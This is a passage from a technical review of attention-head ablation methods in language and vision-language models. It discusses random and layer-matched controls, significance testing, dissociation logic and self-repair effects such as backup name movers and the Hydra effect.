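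Someone must then judge the text, and wrong answers can fail in very different ways. Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, studied two kinds of head. A retrieval head attends to the word the model is copying when it copies a fact from a long text. A retrieval-transition head attends to a word in one language while the model writes its equivalent in another. Patel and colleagues switched off the top 25 heads of each kind in Qwen2.5-7B and collected the exam questions that the intact model answered correctly but both pruned versions got wrong. A larger language model then sorted the failures. In German, 13% of the failures were incoherent, with broken sentences or endless repetition, when the retrieval heads were off, compared with 64% when the transition heads were off. Most of the other failures were fluent but had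 missing or false information.

One of the researchers labelled 50 of the failures without seeing the larger model's labels, and 39 of the labels matched. Most of the mismatches involved a third category, "other". In the 40 cases where neither label was "other", 37 matched, so the difference between 13% and 64% is probably real.

If a model can no longer write a German sentence, its lower exam score is weak evidence about whether the removed heads helped it find the answer. Repetition is also hard to interpret. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that removing the top 3% of induction heads sharply reduced repetition in generated text, while removing more heads brought some of it back.

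One check for general damage is to measure how well the pruned model predicts ordinary text. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) measures this on 10,000 educational web pages. If pruning makes the model much worse at predicting unrelated pages, a drop on the task of interest is not evidence that the pruned heads have a specific role in that task.

### Five heads in GPT-2 small

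*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) combined most of these precautions in an experiment that ran in 199 seconds without a graphics processor. The model was GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads in 12 layers. In the main task, the model read four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and had to produce the fourth. The comparison task was to add two numbers from 1 to 20. Huang generated 200 examples for each task.

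GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right and none of the sums, so no ablation could lower its accuracy on the sums. On the copying examples, the right word had an average log-probability of −0.83, equivalent to a probability of about 0.44. It could lose a lot of that probability before another word overtook it and accuracy fell. Huang therefore measured each head's effect by the fall in log-probability.

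The experiment grew out of an audit of existing code, which tried to remove a head by zeroing part of the layer's output after $W_O$, where the heads' contributions are already mixed. Huang zeroed each head this way and then correctly, before $W_O$. The two sets of 144 effects had a correlation of only 0.057. The two methods also gave entirely different lists of the five most important heads, so anyone relying on the original code would have studied the wrong ones.

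With the ablation in the right place, Huang chose the five heads whose removal did the most harm on half of the copying examples, then measured their effects on the held-out half. Removing one of these heads lowered the right word's log-probability by 0.412 nats on average, which multiplies its probability by about 0.66.

Huang compared this with 1,000 random sets of five heads, and with 1,000 layer-matched sets. Three of the chosen heads were in the first layer, one in the second and one in the last, so each matched set had the same number from each of those layers but none of the chosen heads. If $k$ of $B$ random sets do at least as well as the chosen set, the p-value is

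$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}.$$

None of the 1,000 sets of either kind did as well, which gives $p = 1/1001$, or about 0.001. Huang repeated the experiment with DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads.

| Measurement | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying accuracy, all heads on | 99.5% | 90.0% |
| Correlation between wrongly and correctly placed ablation | 0.057 | 0.001 |
| Held-out effect of the five chosen heads (nats) | 0.412 | 0.586 |
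| Held-out effect of random heads | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Held-out effect of layer-matched heads | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Effect on copying minus effect on sums, chosen heads | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| The same difference for random heads | 0.011 | 0.023 |
| p-value for that difference | 0.078 | 0.001 |

The ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same in both halves of the data (rank correlation 0.974). With a ranking this stable, the top five were almost certain to beat random sets, so the held-out half is the stronger evidence. Huang calculated each set's effect by averaging the effects of removing its heads one at a time, so the result doesn't show what would happen if all five were removed together.

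It is much less clear that the five heads are specific to copying. Removing them also lowered the log-probability of the right sums by about 0.27 nats, roughly two-thirds of the effect on copying. About 77 of the 1,000 random sets produced a difference between the two tasks at least as large, which gives the p-value of 0.078. Huang had committed in advance to a single rerun with 500 examples per task. In that rerun, removing the chosen heads again hurt copying more than removing either kind of control, but the difference between tasks shrank to 0.056 nats and its p-value rose to 0.274. The evidence for a specific role in GPT-2 small therefore weakened with more data, although the difference between tasks was clear in DistilGPT2.

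The sums are not an ideal comparison, because GPT-2 small can't do them. It gives the right sum a probability of about 0.0006 on average, which may depend more on how readily it writes any number than on arithmetic. A task the model can do would better test whether the heads matter only for copying.

### Random heads also do damage

Switching off many heads at once can harm a model no matter which heads are chosen. Patel and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, in English, Chinese, German and Swahili. The intact model got 24.7% right on average. The table shows its score with different heads switched off.

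| Number of heads switched off, out of 784 | Random heads | Retrieval heads | Retrieval-transition heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 19.2 | 21.4 | 12.3 |
| 25 | 23.3 | 19.7 | 7.7 |
| 50 | 13.1 | 4.2 | 1.3 |

Switching off 50 retrieval heads lowered the mathematics score from 24.7 to 4.2, but switching off 50 random heads lowered it to 13.1, so over half of the 20.5-point drop might have happened with any 50 heads. The full drop may therefore overstate how much the model needs its retrieval heads for mathematics. With 15 heads off, the random set did slightly more harm than the retrieval heads. Switching off transition heads lowered the score the most at every set size.

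The control has to measure the effect of switching off random heads on the same test used for the heads under study. On a broad multilingual exam, switching off 50 random heads lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average only from 36.6 to 33.7, while switching off 50 retrieval heads lowered it to 12.3. Using the exam's random result as the control for the mathematics problems would have badly underestimated the general damage there.

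Part of that damage could come from the pruning method. Patel and colleagues say that they set all of a head's attention scores to −1,000,000,000 before the softmax so that its attention weights would approach zero. But the softmax turns equal scores into uniform weights, however low the scores are. If their code follows this formula, pruning would have made idle heads active, and the random sets could have included many of these heads.

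In the random column, pruning 25 heads did less harm than pruning 15, which also shows how much the result depends on which heads are drawn. Patel and colleagues give one random result for each number of heads, so readers cannot tell whether 13.1 is typical of 50 random heads.

Kadir and Sonntag measured this variation in Qwen3-VL-8B. They used twelve versions of an attention score to pick sets of 100 heads, forced each set to attend to one part of a picture, and measured how far the answer followed. Random sets from the same layers gave results from −0.34 to +0.84, and none of the twelve chosen sets did significantly better than its matched random sets. Two earlier studies of such heads had each compared its chosen heads with a single random set, which could have fallen anywhere in that range.

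A second test gave a much clearer result. Kadir and Sonntag stopped the heads in each set from attending to the picture and measured how much more the right answer's probability fell when the picture was relevant than when it was not. The random sets scored almost exactly zero. Two of the chosen sets scored 0.116 and 0.126, higher than all 250 of their matched random sets. Sets built to cause general damage, including whole layers, scored no more than 0.025.

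The number of random sets limits how small a p-value can be. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that 20 sets are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05, since the minimum is then 1/21, or 0.048. That is enough for one test, but Kadir and Sonntag tested twelve sets of heads, and their correction for multiple tests multiplies the smallest p-value by twelve. With 20 random sets, the lowest possible corrected value would have been 0.57. They used 250, which lowered it to 12/251, or 0.048, so their two best sets only just passed.

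Matching the layers matters because removing heads does more damage in some layers than in others. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) studied heads in Gemma models that respond to the abstract structure of an everyday problem, such as "north of" versus "south of", and heads that respond to its particular content, such as a painting versus a mountain. They zeroed each group and measured how closely the model's pattern of right and wrong answers still matched people's. Removing the abstract heads made less difference than removing random ones, which may mean that the abstract heads play little part in producing human-like answers. The difference could also be partly an effect of depth, because the abstract heads tended to be in later layers than the content heads, while the random sets, five for each size, came from all the remaining heads. *Which Attention Heads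 are like the Human Head?* (2026) has the same limitation because its five random orderings match the number of heads but not their layers.

### Trying many heads on one question

A user who keeps switching off heads until the answer changes will usually succeed. Suppose that each of the 136 heads in VisQA's model has a 2% chance of flipping a given answer for reasons unrelated to what the user is looking for. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one head flips it is

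$$1 - 0.98^{136} \approx 0.94.$$

The user should expect two or three such heads. If the answer was almost a tie to begin with, there could be many more.

The flip is real, since turning off the same head for the same question will give the same result again. But it doesn't show that the head has a particular job, such as recognising mirrors, because the user would have found some head that flipped the answer whatever the question was about. It is also easy to invent an explanation afterwards, because an attention map nearly always has at least one large weight on a plausible word.

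*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. In a standard analysis, some brain regions seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reproduces the problem with a language model that has random weights and so has learned nothing. On 300 film reviews, some of the model's internal values still correlated with whether a review was positive, at p < 0.05. Correcting for the number of tests would remove these correlations.

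Choosing the best of many heads also exaggerates their effects. If 144 heads all had the same true effect and the measurements differed only by noise, the top five would still lie about two standard deviations above the average, but they would fall back to it on new questions. Huang's five heads still had larger effects than the others on the held-out half, so their effect on copying is convincing.

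The same problem arises when a user tries several wordings, photographs, replacements or measures and remembers only the combination that worked. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory experiments, which look for a hypothesis, from confirmatory ones, which test it. Pruning heads with a mouse is exploratory, so a user can reasonably try 50 heads as long as they don't interpret the result for the 50th as if it were the only one they had tried.

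### A procedure for one session

A user of an interactive tool can follow these steps without much extra work:

1. Write down the right answer, the wrong answer to compare it with, the heads to switch off, and the expected result. Record the intact model's margin. If it is close to zero, choose another question, since almost anything could flip this one.
2. Switch off the chosen heads. Record the new margin and both answers' scores as well as whether the answer changed. If the model writes text, turn off random sampling and read the whole answer for signs of incoherence.
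3. Switch off at least 20 random sets of the same size, drawn from the same layers but without the chosen heads. Count how many lower the margin by as much.
4. With the chosen heads off, ask a few questions that the model normally answers correctly and that shouldn't depend on them.
5. Keep a list of every head and question tried, including those with no effect. Test any promising head again on new questions, as VisQA's developers did in one case with 34.

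At two seconds a run, the 20 random sets take 40 seconds. A tool could easily run them automatically.

The procedure needs some judgement for the question "Is the person wearing shorts?" The answer changed to "no" when all four heads in the first language-to-vision layer were switched off, so the layer has no other heads of that type for a strictly matched control. The closest substitute is to switch off all four language-to-vision heads in each of the other four cross-modal layers, one layer at a time. Four comparisons can't give a p-value below 1/5, but they would still be informative, because a model that has lost information from the picture for any reason might fall back on "no", the more common answer. If switching off the heads in the later layers also produced "no", there would be little reason to think the first layer has a special role in finding the shorts.

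## From one question to a kind of question

Jaunet and colleagues, who developed VisQA, tested one of their pruning results well beyond the question that prompted it. They asked the model "Are there both knives and pizzas in this image?" about a photograph with no knife in it, and the model answered "yes", the most frequent answer. When they asked only about knives, it correctly answered "no". It also answered "no" when they named the pizzas first and the knives second. They concluded that the model ignores the first of two items joined by "and".

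The attention maps suggested a cause. Hardly any heads attended to "and", but 19 attended strongly to "both". Those 19 were about a third of the 56 heads that move information among the words of the question (36 in the language-only layers and 20 in the cross-modal layers). When all 19 were set to uniform attention, the model answered "no" whichever item came first.

That is still a single yes/no answer, and pruning so many heads could change it for many reasons. Jaunet and colleagues therefore pruned the same 19 heads for all 34 questions containing "and" in their evaluation data, in both word orders.

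| Word order | Right answers, all heads on | Right answers, 19 heads pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% (21 of 34) | 76% (26 of 34) |
| Items around "and" swapped | 64% (22 of 34) | 74% (25 of 34) |

The counts are the nearest whole numbers to the published percentages. The gain is five questions in the original order and three in the other.

### Whether five questions are enough

Both versions of the model answer the same 34 questions, so the appropriate test is a paired one. Only the questions that change from wrong to right, or from right to wrong, say anything about the pruning. If pruning made no real difference to accuracy, each change would be equally likely to go either way. With $b$ repaired answers and a smaller number $c$ of broken ones, the two-sided p-value is

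$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{c}\binom{b+c}{i}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}.$$

The totals give only the difference $b-c$, which is 5. In the most favourable case, pruning repaired five answers and broke none, which gives $p = 2/32 = 0.0625$. If it repaired seven and broke two, $p$ is 0.18. For the swapped questions, the most favourable case is three answers repaired and none broken, which gives $p = 0.25$. The two orders use the same pictures and items, so they can't count as 68 separate questions.

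The developers expected an improvement because they had already seen pruning repair the answer about knives and pizzas. If that question is among the 34, it shouldn't count as new evidence. Without it, there are at most four net repairs, and even halving the p-value to reflect the expected improvement only brings it down to 0.0625.

Jaunet and colleagues don't report pruning 19 random heads for comparison, though they could have drawn many such sets from the other 37 heads that move information among words. This control matters because the model's mistake was to answer "yes". If it answers "yes" too often to questions of this kind, any pruning that makes "no" more likely could raise its score, even if the pruned heads have nothing to do with "both".

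The accuracies are also a weak test of the original explanation. If the model always ignores the first item, swapping the items corrects its answers where the missing item came first and makes them wrong where it came second, so the total may hardly change. Scores of 62% and 64% are consistent with that, but also with word order making no difference. A better measure is the number of questions whose answer changes when the items are swapped. If the explanation is right, this number should be high with all heads on and much lower after pruning.

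The result is promising but needs more questions to confirm it. With 100 questions and the same rate of net gain, even 25 repairs against 10 breakages would give a p-value of about 0.02. VisQA's developers could have found more questions of this kind in GQA, since the tool's 1,500 pairs are only a default.

### Which kinds of head the model needs

In *How Transferable are Reasoning Patterns in VQA?*, Kervadec, Jaunet and colleagues (2021) pruned whole types of head and measured accuracy over GQA's validation questions. Each type of head updates either the word vectors or the object vectors, using information from one of those two sets. The researchers used the model that receives hand-marked objects, which has the same 136 heads, and they also pruned by imposing uniform attention.

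| Heads pruned | Vectors they update | Where the information comes from | Number of heads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0 | 91.5% |
| Language | Words | Words | 56 | 37.9% |
| Vision | Objects | Objects | 40 | 91.4% |
| Vision-to-language | Words | Objects | 20 | 52.8% |
| Language-to-vision | Objects | Words | 20 | 68.1% |

The head counts for the language and vision types include the heads of those types in the cross-modal layers, an assumption based on the paper's notation.

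Pruning the vision heads lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points, but pruning the language-to-vision heads lowered it by 23.4 points, nearly quadrupling the error rate from 8.5% to 31.9%. Kervadec and colleagues write that pruning hardly affects either group's contribution to performance, which is true only of the vision heads. The 23.4-point drop is small only compared with the other two, larger drops. If the published figure is correct, the model depends considerably on using words to select which objects to process.

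The comparison between types also depends on how many heads of each type were pruned. Pruning 56 language heads lowered the score by 53.6 points, or about 1 point per head, while pruning 20 vision-to-language heads lowered it by 38.7, or about 1.9 per head. These averages are crude because the effects of pruning individual heads don't simply add up, but they are a reason not to conclude that a language head typically matters more than a vision-to-language head.

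Kervadec and colleagues found that many of the vision heads already spread their attention almost evenly. Imposing uniform attention on such a head changes very little, so the result for these heads is less interesting than it first seems. The model evidently doesn't need selective attention among objects, but it might still need the averages that those heads pass on, which zero ablation could have tested.

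They suggest that most of the reasoning happens in the word vectors, to which the model adds information from the picture. One reason may be that the model takes its answer from those vectors. That would also explain the large drop for the vision-to-language heads, the only heads that carry information about objects to those vectors.

### Different questions, different curves

An average over all questions can hide the importance of a head that matters for only one kind. Kervadec and colleagues used GQA's labels to distinguish 54 functions that a question can require, such as filtering objects by colour or verifying a size. On questions that required choosing a colour, three of the four heads in one cross-modal layer focused sharply, while the fourth spread its attention evenly. Across all questions, these heads switched between focused and even attention.

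To see whether pruning also affected some functions more than others, they pruned a growing number of randomly chosen heads in the cross-modal layers, from none to all. Accuracy on "choose" and "filter" questions held up until they had pruned a large share of the heads. On "verify" and "and" questions, it fell steeply early in the pruning. In the model that used the ordinary object detector, there was no clear relation between the kind of question and how accuracy changed with pruning.

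The early fall on "and" questions suggests that random pruning doesn't usually improve such answers, which slightly favours Jaunet and colleagues' explanation of the knives and pizzas example. But it is a poor substitute for the missing control, because the model with hand-marked objects makes few errors for pruning to fix, and most of the 19 heads were in the language-only layers, which this experiment did not prune.

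A steep curve also doesn't show that a function has its own heads. A question that takes several steps may fail as soon as any step fails, so it could be fragile even if every kind of question uses the same heads.

### Single heads and whole layers

When Gao and colleagues removed VisualBERT's 144 heads one at a time, most effects on their twelve types of question were small, perhaps partly because other heads can do the same work. They also skipped each of the twelve layers, which had much larger effects. Skipping the fourth layer lowered accuracy by 29.04% of its original value on counting questions and by 41.89% on "absurd" questions, which ask about something that isn't in the picture.

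Although no single head in that layer matters much alone, skipping the layer doesn't show that the heads matter together, because it also removes the feed-forward part. In another experiment, Gao and colleagues kept the feed-forward part and one head. When they kept the best head, accuracy fell by only 0.54% on absurd questions and by 4.17% on counting questions. The layer as a whole is important, but most of its heads are not important for these questions. These figures slightly understate the loss, since the best head was chosen from twelve using the same data.

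Gao and colleagues emphasise a pattern in which questions that need more reasoning depend on higher layers. Skipping any layer from the sixth upwards changed accuracy on whether an object was present by less than 0.1%, while skipping the ninth lowered accuracy on recognising activities by 16.45%. The pattern is uneven, though, because questions about position, which also need reasoning, depended most on the fourth and fifth layers.

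The largest drop from removing a single head was on questions about the uses of objects, where the model lost a net total of only six of about 52 right answers. Even if removing that head corrected no wrong answers, the paired test gives $p = 0.03$, which is unremarkable for the largest drop among 144 heads.

Skipping the fifth layer produced a net 21 fewer correct answers on the same questions. Even in the worst case for the significance test, where skipping it made all 52 right answers wrong and 31 wrong answers right, $p$ would be about 0.03. If it corrected only a few answers, $p$ would be far smaller. So the small sample is a serious problem for the single-head result but much less of one for the layer result.

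### One-way and two-way dissociation

Suppose removing a set of heads, A, lowers a model's score on mathematics by 40 points and its score on general knowledge by 1. This one-way dissociation may mean that A contributes specifically to mathematics, or only that mathematics is easier to disrupt. A single slip can ruin a long calculation, but even a badly damaged model can still choose the right answer to a multiple-choice question.

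A two-way dissociation adds a second set, B, whose removal harms general knowledge but largely spares mathematics. If $\Delta_{A,1}$ is the drop on task 1 when A is removed, the pattern is

$$\Delta_{A,1} > \Delta_{B,1} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta_{A,2} < \Delta_{B,2}.$$

Removing A lowers the score on one task more than removing B does, while the reverse is true on the other task. This can't be just because one task is more fragile than the other. If both scores depended only on the model's overall condition, the removal that damaged the model more would do at least as much harm as the other removal on both tasks.

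Gao and colleagues' results contain a two-way dissociation between layers, although they don't present it as one. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to the intact model.

| Layer skipped | Colour questions | Activity questions |
|---|---|---|
| Second | −10.83% | +4.65% |
| Seventh | −1.00% | −15.17% |

This pair was selected from a table of 144 results, but the activity figure for the seventh layer represents a net loss of roughly 190 answers, far too many to be due to chance. The dissociation applies to whole layers, including their feed-forward parts, so it doesn't show that any particular head is specific to colour or activity.

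The "and" experiment shows neither kind of dissociation, because Jaunet and colleagues report the effect of the 19 heads on only one kind of question.

### Five heads and a mathematics test

Newer models have many more heads, so searching through them takes longer. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, estimate the effect of every head without testing any of them alone. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, they zeroed about 20 heads at a time and scored the model on 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school math word problems. They did this 100 times with different groups of heads, so each head was off in about two runs.

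Let $y$ be the list of scores, and let $\Phi$ be a table with one row per run and one column per head, containing 1 where a head was off and 0 where it was on. The method looks for a list $x$ of head effects that explains the scores:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x}\ \frac{1}{2M}\,\lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert x \rVert_1.$$

$M$ is the number of runs and $\beta_0$ is the baseline score. With 1,024 unknown effects and 100 scores, countless sets of effects would fit the scores. The last term penalises the total size of the effects, which pushes most of them to zero. The method therefore assumes that few heads matter and that their effects roughly add up.

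Removing the five heads whose removal was estimated to be most harmful lowered the full GSM8K score by 40.6 points, from 78.5% to about 38%. Removing five random heads lowered it by about 6 points, with a standard deviation of 5.8. Replacing the chosen heads' outputs with averages instead of zeros lowered the score by 36.3 points, so the result doesn't depend much on which replacement is used.

Pruning the same five heads lowered the average of four general tests by 1.0 point. Pruning random heads lowered it by about 1.1 points, so pruning the chosen heads did no unusual general damage. This is a convincing one-way dissociation. The effect isn't limited to the wording of GSM8K, because pruning these heads also lowered the score on a separate arithmetic test by 60.2 points, and pruning heads found with that test lowered the GSM8K score by 37.2 points.

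The exact list of five heads is much less reliable than the drop. With 100 runs, the search found on average only a third of the five heads that ranked highest when Bair and colleagues removed heads one at a time. Two heads account for about 35 points of the drop, and the other three on the list vary. Bair and colleagues note that earlier work had linked these two heads to arithmetic, one attending to the first number in an expression and the other to the second.

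Another reason for the specificity is that Bair and colleagues excluded "universal" heads, whose removal harms many tasks at once. Removing one from the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B lowered GSM8K accuracy from 78.5% to 1.2% and made the model repeat itself. A search on mathematics alone can return such a head, and only by testing other tasks can researchers tell that it isn't specific to mathematics.

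Small test sets are a problem here too. Bair and colleagues used only 12 prompts for one of their other tasks, producing swear words. In Qwen-2.5-14B, removing the five chosen heads reduced the number of swear words by 32.6% on average, with a standard deviation of 30.2 between searches.

### A two-way dissociation, and what it separates

Bair and colleagues' per-task results don't include tests of mathematics heads on coding or coding heads on mathematics, so they can't establish a two-way dissociation between those two skills. Their results for a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, do show one between mathematics and MMLU, the broad exam-style test.

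| Heads removed | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 60.4% |
| Five mathematics heads | 24.8% | 59.2% |
| One head in the first layer | 64.4% | 23.7% |

Removing the single head left the model no better at MMLU than guessing, which would score 25%, but the model still solved mathematics problems almost as well as before. The two tests depend on different heads.

The single head's function is less clear. Removing it also reduced scores to about chance on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. But the head matters just as much for ordinary exam questions, and removing it did not affect scores on another set of science questions. A tester who looked only at WMDP might therefore wrongly conclude that the head stores dangerous knowledge. Bair and colleagues suggest that it helps the model process the format of MMLU and WMDP, which is plausible for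 a head in the first layer, where the model has barely begun to combine words. They found no such head in the larger Llama-3.1-8B.

A two-way dissociation between two tests therefore doesn't prove that the abilities they are named after are separate. Asking the same questions in another format would help show whether the abilities differ or only the tests do.

Researchers also use the term "double dissociation" for results that involve no pruning. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the vectors that each layer adds to the residual stream. In the middle layers, the classifiers became better at recognising an abstract pattern, such as the one shared by "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", and worse at recognising the words themselves. They call this a double dissociation, but it only shows what a classifier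 can read from the vectors and doesn't test whether the model depends on that information.

The pruning experiment on Gemma3-12B-IT tested how removing different groups of attention heads affects reasoning performance. Removing heads that seemed to combine information did the most harm, removing random heads did less, and removing heads that seemed to preserve information did the least. The experiment tested only reasoning, so it does not show a dissociation between abilities. The first group lies mostly in the middle layers and the last mostly in the outer ones, so depth may explain part of the difference.

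### Heads sorted by function in vision-language models

In *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) tried to sort heads by eight functions, including recognising objects, recalling facts and doing mathematics. They had a language model break 1,409 questions about images into 5,744 smaller ones, each labelled with one function, and people checked the results. For every head and function, they trained a classifier to tell from the head's output whether the model was answering a question labelled with that function. They then suppressed the 10% of heads with the most accurate classifiers.

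In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, suppressing the mathematics heads reduced accuracy on mathematics questions to zero, compared with 66% when the same number of random heads were suppressed. For inference, the figures were 1% and 85%. Judging by the scores, the mathematics result probably rests on only about 41 questions, but the difference is large enough to be convincing. For two of the eight functions, recalling visual knowledge and extracting information from text, the difference between suppressing chosen and random heads was not significant.

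Jiang and colleagues also suppressed the heads for one function while testing another, and report that a function depended more on its own heads than on another function's. If this holds in both directions for the same two functions, it is a two-way dissociation. The separation isn't complete, because 18% of the selected heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B belonged to more than one function.

Another of their experiments seems to suggest the opposite. They suppressed the heads for an early step, such as recalling a fact, and scored the later steps that the model had originally got right. When they suppressed the heads for language recall, only 17% of the mathematics answers stayed right. Jiang and colleagues see this as evidence of a hierarchy among the heads. But the model received its own earlier answers as input for the later steps, so a wrong fact could have spoiled a calculation even if the mathematics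 heads worked normally. Giving the model the correct earlier answers would help distinguish between the two explanations.

Results on outside tests were mixed. On Clevr-Math, a set of arithmetic questions about simple scenes, suppressing the mathematics heads lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score from 94% to 0% and InternVL3-8B's from 93% to 13%, but InternVL3-2B's rose from 20% to 29%. On OK-VQA, which requires outside knowledge, suppressing the heads for recognising objects lowered one model's score from 54% to 7% and changed the other five by at most 3 points. Only four of the twelve scores fell by more than 10 points, although Jiang and colleagues describe a significant drop across all models.

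### Naming an object and finding it

*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026) compares two tasks on the same photographs, using two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and one of InternVL-3.5. The model either lists the objects it sees (classification) or gives the coordinates of a box around a named object (localization).

A model may report a keyboard because the image shows a desk, so the researchers digitally removed each target object and filled in the background. They kept an example only if the model identified the object in the original photograph but not in the altered one. This left 2,248 objects in 1,720 images for which all three models evidently relied on the object itself. The same filter would improve many pruning tests, because pruning a head that carries information about an object can't affect the answer much if the model relies on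 the background.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues separated localization from classification without changing any attention heads. When they shuffled the vectors for the parts of the image, InternVL's localization score fell from 72.6% to 4.7%, while its classification score fell only from 83.3% to 81.2%. This is a one-way dissociation, since the model needs the arrangement of the image to find an object but hardly needs it to name one.

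Only a few heads accounted for most of the effect in each task, and the most important heads for classification and localization were largely different. Yet localization also depended on the heads that were critical for classification. Schaumlöffel and colleagues infer that the models identify an object first and then locate it. If so, removing the classification heads should harm both tasks, while removing the localization heads should harm only localization.

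The answer format complicates this, as it did with MMLU. One task ends in a list of names and the other in a set of coordinates, so some of the localization heads may help the model write coordinates rather than find the object. Asking whether the object is on the left or the right would test localization without requiring numbers.

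## Heads that compensate for one another

If either of two heads can supply the answer to a question, the model can still answer with one of them switched off, but not with both off. A tester who switches them off one at a time will see no change and may wrongly conclude that neither head is involved.

The interaction term measures what single removals miss. Let $E(A)$ be the effect of removing head $A$, on a scale where 1 means that the model loses the answer completely, and let $E(A,B)$ be the effect of removing both heads. Then

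$$I(A,B) = E(A,B) - E(A) - E(B).$$

| How the two heads combine | $E(A)$ | $E(B)$ | $E(A,B)$ | $I(A,B)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Each supplies half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| The model needs both | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Removing one head at a time causes no loss when either of two heads is enough, because the other head compensates. If the model needs both heads, removing either one causes the same loss, so adding the two results together counts that loss twice.

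Two heads can each be enough because both write the answer every time, or the second may write more of it when the first is missing. The latter is self-repair, in which other components' contributions change after a tester removes one, partly restoring the behaviour. A head that contributes little until another is removed is a backup head. Removing heads can have the same effects with or without self-repair, so a tester has to compare what the second head writes before and after removing the first. Heads in the same layer can't respond to each other's removal because they all take the same input.

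### Three name movers and eight backups

The best-known case of self-repair comes from GPT-2 small, which completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how the model does this and found 26 heads involved.

At the second "John", some heads attend back to the first and record that the name has occurred twice. Other heads carry this information to the last position, where it makes later heads attend less to "John". Finally, three heads called name movers attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Two of them are in layer 9 and one is in layer 10, counting from zero. On average, they give the right name 0.59 of their attention.

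Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three name movers with averages taken from sentences with three unrelated names. The model's average logit margin between the right name and the other one fell by only 5%, from 3.56 to about 3.38. They had expected the model to fail without these heads.

They then looked for heads that had a large direct effect on the answer once the name movers were removed, and called the eight strongest "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of these behaved much like name movers, two copied both names about equally, and two favoured the giver's name, which is the wrong answer.

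Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the removal and measured the interaction. The intact model's margin was 2.57, and removing the three name movers lowered it by 0.28. Removing the name movers together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Testing the heads separately therefore misses nearly half of the joint damage.

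Gong and colleagues also measured how much the eight backups add directly to the margin, without passing through any other component. Removing the name movers raised this contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. The backups were evidently already contributing before the removal, which matters for a dispute described below. A tester would be badly wrong to conclude from the 0.28 fall in the margin that the name movers hardly matter.

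### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network so that it learns to work without them. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general cause.

Their model was a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind. They gave it 1,209 prompts that test factual recall, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and ablated a whole attention layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. For each layer, they compared the direct effect with the total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they ablate the layer and recompute everything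 after it.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect, even though ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 caused those in layer 20 to contribute more. McGrath and colleagues called this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

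Later feed-forward layers also compensated. They normally lowered the logit of the top answer, but they lowered it less when an attention layer stopped raising it. In the middle of the network, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Ablating a layer there that adds 1 to the logit would therefore reduce it by only about 0.3.

### Partial and noisy repair

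McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers on one kind of prompt. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads from several models on ordinary text, using up to a million tokens for each model. They define self-repair as the change in the right token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

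Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied so much from token to token that an average is a poor guide to any single prompt. Sometimes the model overcorrected, and the right token ended up with a higher logit than before the head was removed. Some heads had a substantial direct effect that bore no clear relation to the result of removing them. Multiplying the measured effect by a standard correction for self-repair is therefore unreliable for a user who asks one question.

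Part of the repair involves no other head. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$ and everything left in the stream counts for more. If nothing but this normalisation comes after the head,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

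where DE is the head's direct effect. Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The change is $0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.21$. More than half of the head's contribution seems to have been repaired, although no other component has responded.

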